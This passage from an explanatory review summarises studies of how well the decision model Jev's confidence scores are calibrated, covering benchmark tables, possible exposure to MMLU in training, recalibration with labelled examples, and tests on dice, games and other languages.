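The error was much larger when a request contained many yes/no questions, such as whether a comment expresses each of 28 emotions. In that case, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, but the correct answer was yes only 4.1% of the time. Deußer and colleagues point out that Jev answers each question separately, so its answers don't reflect that a comment usually expresses only one or two emotions.

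A new threshold can fix such errors if the ranking is good. On a set of unfair contract terms, the AUROC was 0.994. Thresholds chosen using 1,000 other examples raised the F1 score, which rewards finding the unfair terms without raising false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75. On German contract clauses that may be legally void, the AUROC was only 0.784, and a new threshold didn't help.

Deußer and colleagues also ran two ordinary open-weight language models on the same requests, using the probabilities of the answer codes. The ECE figures are:

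| Type of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list, pooled | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Single yes/no question | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes/no questions at once | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |
| Average of 33 datasets | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |

Jev was more accurate than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets and less accurate on 9. But the two were equally well calibrated when every dataset had the same weight, so the benchmark is little evidence that RLCD achieved something ordinary training can't. Nobody outside TypeSafe knows how large Jev is, so any comparison of training methods is a guess.

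Jev's confidence was useful for deciding which answers to accept, and so was Qwen's. This table shows the accuracy on all answers and on the half that each model was most confident about:

| Dataset | Jev, all | Jev, top half | Qwen, all | Qwen, top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (bank customers' messages) | 79.7% | 96.3% | 77.4% | 94.5% |
| ANLI (logical inference) | 73.9% | 86.9% | 74.0% | 88.0% |
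| MMLU (exam questions) | 91.8% | 98.1% | 81.7% | 97.6% |
| Belebele (reading in 122 languages) | 86.7% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 97.7% |

The gain on Belebele is less impressive than it looks. Jev's accuracy there ranged from 97.2% in English to 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde, so someone could also have removed many errors by looking only at each question's language.

### Had Jev seen the exam questions?

The MMLU result may not reflect how Jev would do on new exam questions. Jev doesn't write out any reasoning, and TypeSafe itself lists arithmetic as a weakness. Yet Jev got 94.3% of MMLU's calculation-heavy questions right, compared with 91.3% of the others. Both open models did clearly worse on the calculation-heavy questions (Qwen got 74.7% of them right, compared with 83.0% of the others). Jev also did worse on calculation-heavy questions in C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark.

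Deußer and colleagues moved every answer option to a different letter, which would hurt a model that had memorized the correct letters, but Jev still got 94.3%. When they removed the question and left only the subject and the options, accuracy fell to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so Jev hadn't simply learned which options tend to be right.

Neither check can detect a model that has memorized the questions and their answers. Changing the numbers in the problems would be a much better test, but nobody has yet reported doing this. Deußer and colleagues think exposure to MMLU in training is the most plausible explanation, and I see no better one in their data.

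Only TypeSafe could confirm it. If it is right, the low ECE on MMLU (0.025) is weak evidence of how well calibrated Jev is on unfamiliar exams, and the same doubt applies to results on other old English benchmarks.

### Calibration in games

The Bonn researchers also had Jev play five text-based games, choosing one action at a time. In Blackjack, where the best action follows from the visible cards, its probabilities were informative. Jev chose the best action in 99.9% of decisions where its top probability was at least 0.9, and in 72.7% of those where that probability was below 0.6, so it was underconfident in the second group.

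In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, Jev's top probability averaged 0.70 for right moves and 0.69 for wrong ones. In ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, it averaged 0.43, but Jev agreed with the expert's action only 17.9% of the time. The true gap is probably smaller, because several actions can be equally good and the researchers counted only the expert's as correct. Still, Jev's good calibration on single questions didn't carry over to sequences of decisions.

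### Bank messages and crash reports

Islam, a data engineer at the company Verne, tested Jev on 1,232 messages from Banking77, a dataset in which a bank's customers describe one of 77 kinds of problem. Jev's average confidence was 88.1%, its accuracy 79.5% and its ECE 0.086. Deußer and colleagues had found an ECE of 0.087 on 3,076 messages from the same dataset. The agreement shows that two teams using their own requests can reproduce the measurement, but the figure may not hold for other banks, since both teams used the same dataset.

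Most of the calibration error was in the middle of the scale, where only 44% of answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, meaning complete certainty. Of these, 97.5% were right and about 13 answers were wrong.

Temperature scaling fitted on 50 marked messages cut the median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and fitting it on 400 cut it only to 0.058. Temperature scaling can't change probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and Jev gave the right category a probability of 0 in 6.2% of the messages. A company that wanted 95% of its automatic decisions to be right could have handled about 58% to 60% of the messages without human review.

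A test on police reports found the opposite error, with scores that were too cautious. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, used Jev to extract facts from Texas officers' accounts of car crashes, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep. They compared its probabilities with 2,416 judgments by people who had read the same accounts. Islam quotes their calibration slope as 1.63. This slope, from a regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the scores, is 1 if the scores are as extreme as they should be, below 1 if they are too extreme and above 1 if they are too cautious. With a slope of 1.63 and no other error, a score of 0.90 should be 0.97, and a score of 0.10 should be 0.03.

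Rafe and Das also report that Jev's probabilities overstated how common the facts were. This is consistent with underconfidence because most of the facts are rare. When the right answer is nearly always "no", an underconfident model gives "yes" too much probability. Deußer and colleagues found the same when they asked about many rare labels at once.

Recalibration reduced the calibration error in the crash data from 0.0231 to 0.0069 on judgments that Rafe and Das had not used for fitting. The 0.0231 isn't comparable with the 0.086 for bank messages, because a model can get a low ECE on rare facts by always answering 0. If a fact appears in 2% of reports, that model's ECE is only 0.02. Jev also returned probabilities with only two decimals, so if a fact appears in 2 of every 1,000 reports, the nearest available values are 0.00 and 0.01, and both are wrong.

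### Social science, medicine and other languages

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev on 18 labelling tasks, such as recognizing persuasion, stance or politeness. Jev's median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.157, lower than the error for the stated confidence of 16 of the 19 language models compared. The other three, all Claude models, had lower errors than Jev, the lowest being 0.066. Before the test, Ibrahim and Zaki predicted that at least 85% of Jev's answers with confidence of 0.9 or higher would be right on the median task, but only 81.5% were.

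Jev's confidence was almost useless on one task, rating empathy in conversations between people seeking and offering support. Its high-confidence answers were right 38.3% of the time, against a base rate of 37.1%. Trained annotators often disagree about such ratings, so some of the measured error may come from the labels, but a user who relied on a confidence of 0.9 would still have been badly misled.

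*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García, 2026) found that good calibration didn't necessarily help users tell right answers from wrong ones. On medical exam questions, Jev was better calibrated than OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with an ECE of 0.063 compared with 0.146. But when each model answered only the half or so of the questions it was most confident about, they were equally accurate. On difficult diagnostic cases, Jev's confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.645 compared with 0.768 for GPT-6 Sol.

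English is Jev's main language, according to TypeSafe, and a confidence threshold chosen in English often fails in other languages. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) used short English requests to a voice assistant to set a threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers should be right. The threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

Results for Indonesia's regional languages were better on this point. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) found that Jev's confidence fell about as much as its accuracy when the text changed from Indonesian to a regional language, so the calibration error didn't grow. However, withholding the least confident answers left more errors than it did in Indonesian. The paper concludes that confidence separated right from wrong answers less well. Its measure, the average error rate over all possible confidence cut-offs, also rises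 when a model makes more mistakes overall, so this decline may be smaller than it seems.

### Dice, coins and known chances

Jev was far too confident when predicting rolls of a fair die. Islam quotes a GitHub issue in which a user asked Jev 400 times which face the die would show. Jev chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right in 19.0% of the trials. Each face has a 16.7% chance, and luck could easily explain the difference over 400 rolls.

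Asking the question 400 times makes the average more precise, but it is still one question, and a single answer of 0.829 would have shown an error of 66 points. That error disproves the claim that all of Jev's probabilities are calibrated. But few companies will ask Jev to predict dice, and one question can't show how often it makes such errors.

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) reports a broader test, using 365 items whose correct probability can be worked out from the text. Some items state the probability, and others require counting cases or applying Bayes' rule. Jev's probabilities were off by 0.08 on average when it answered a yes/no question, but by 0.24 when it chose between "True" and "False" for the same statement. The larger error arose mostly because Jev gave "True" far too much probability whenever the correct figure was 0.5 or more.

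Porcedda suggests that Jev internally assigns probability to a third answer, "uncertain", and then leaves it out. If the probabilities were 0.400 for "true", 0.233 for "false" and 0.367 for "uncertain", rescaling the first two to add up to 1 would raise "true" to 0.400/0.633, or 0.63. A correction based on this idea halved the error to 0.12, but Porcedda fitted it to the same items used to measure the error, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

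A good fit also doesn't prove that the third answer exists. Jev may instead treat the choice as a request for the better option. If a statement has a 70% chance of being true, "True" is certainly the better option, so giving it a probability near 1 would make sense. This wouldn't explain the results for the die, because no face is a better choice than another.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this weakness because most of their questions have one right answer that a careful reader could find. A company that wants a probability for an uncertain event should therefore test Jev on uncertain events. It should try single yes/no questions first, which were better calibrated than choices from a list in Porcedda's results, although the Bonn data showed the reverse.

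### Open models that come close

Several groups have come close to Jev's results using the plain output probabilities of open models. Geuter and colleagues read the probabilities that Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B gave to each answer letter, without training either model. On OpenDecisions, their own benchmark, the two models scored 79.6 and 79.0 out of 100 for accuracy and calibration combined, compared with 80.1 for Jev. The open models' scores include temperature scaling, because Gemma's probabilities in particular were overconfident.

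Gemma reached 89.0 after ordinary supervised training with a cross-entropy loss. Some of this lead may come from training questions that resembled the test questions, because the same code generated some of both. Training a model of this kind evidently does not require reinforcement learning.

*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) tested a much smaller model, an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B. It answered 81.4% of JevBench's 231 public questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.057 without recalibration. That ECE is hard to interpret because, with so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model could easily get a similar figure by chance.

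*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested decisions inside AI agents and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068 for Jev. Cygnet, an open system with a calibration step, did better at 0.026. A Gemma model without calibration had an ECE of 0.191, with an average confidence of 98% but an accuracy of 79%. Specialized decision models were not always better calibrated. Vega-27B was right 78% of the time, but its average confidence was only 51%.

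TypeSafe has since improved Jev. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) compared models on image tasks and found that the newer version 1.14 had the lowest average ECE, at 0.045. Most of the other results here are for version 1.13 and may not hold for later versions.

### Can one model be calibrated for everyone?

Molas argues that no amount of improvement could make Jev calibrated for every customer. Suppose two companies receive emails that say "Your discount ends tonight". At the first company, 20% of these emails are spam, because most recipients signed up for them, while at the second 80% are. Jev gets the same text and the same question from both companies, so it returns the same probability. If that probability is 0.5, it is off by 30 points for each company, even though it is calibrated for the two together.

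This argument correctly rules out a guarantee of good calibration for all customers, but Jev could still be well calibrated for many of them. On half of the Bonn datasets with a list of options, the ECE was at most 0.03. The argument also assumes that the two inputs are identical. A company could tell Jev what share of its email is spam, or whether the recipient signed up, and Jev could then give different answers. It might not use such information well, though. Molas mentions a test in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads.

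Molas advises treating Jev's outputs as good scores rather than good probabilities, and recalibrating them with a few hundred marked examples. The bank and crash tests support this, and for the bank messages, 50 examples worked nearly as well as 400. Recalibrating can also take fewer marked examples than building a replacement. In Brom's tests, a small open model called Laya needed between 250 and 8,000 to match Jev, and on one dataset it never did.

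The advice works only where the scores rank answers well, and how well they do so also depends on the data. Recalibration would do little for the empathy ratings or the moves in FrozenLake except lower all their confidence scores. A customer therefore needs marked examples to check the ranking as well as to fit the recalibration curve.

A threshold also needs a safety margin. Brom compared ways of using marked examples to choose a threshold in 190 evaluations of Jev and Laya. Picking the threshold that just met the target on the examples failed to give the promised accuracy in 147 evaluations. A method that allowed for sampling error gave it in all 190, but failed in some cases on newly collected data.

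### Does Jev know when it is wrong?

The ECE results and the dice test concern calibration, while the AUROC and the accuracy of the most confident half concern discrimination. None of them is evidence of self-knowledge in the sense used here, because Jev's confidence is computed from its output probabilities and can't contain any information beyond them. To find out whether Jev has more information about its errors than those probabilities contain, researchers would need a second signal, such as its internal activations, which TypeSafe doesn't provide access to.

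A few experiments tested what Jev does when it is unsure. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) added an option to hand a question to a stronger model and told Jev to choose it when unsure, but Jev almost never did. For nearly all the open models in the same test, handing over the questions a model answered least confidently worked better than letting the model choose which ones to hand over. Madrid-García's exam set included 162 questions for which "I don't know or cannot answer" was the right option. Jev chose it for 10.5% of them, and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6%.

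These results count against the idea that Jev acts on its uncertainty, but the test format may partly explain them. Jev picks the option with the highest probability, so it hands over a question only when handing over is more probable than every individual answer. If it gives one answer a probability of 0.4 and handing over 0.3, it will still answer. A more informative test would check whether the probability of handing over rises on the questions Jev gets wrong.

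*What Can't Jev Decide?* also shows that the usefulness of Jev's confidence scores depends on where an error comes from. When Jev made a mistake of its own in working out the final state of a log, its confidence was a useful warning, with an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.03. When the mistake came from an outdated summary in the input, the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. The summary gave Jev a clear but false answer, much as a misconception in the training data would.

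A good AUROC may only mean that a model recognizes the easier kinds of question, so *System Switch* (2026) measured AUROC both overall and among questions with the same right answer. It tested open models similar to Jev. Five of them had similar accuracy (54% to 60%), but their overall AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate had the least informative confidence scores.
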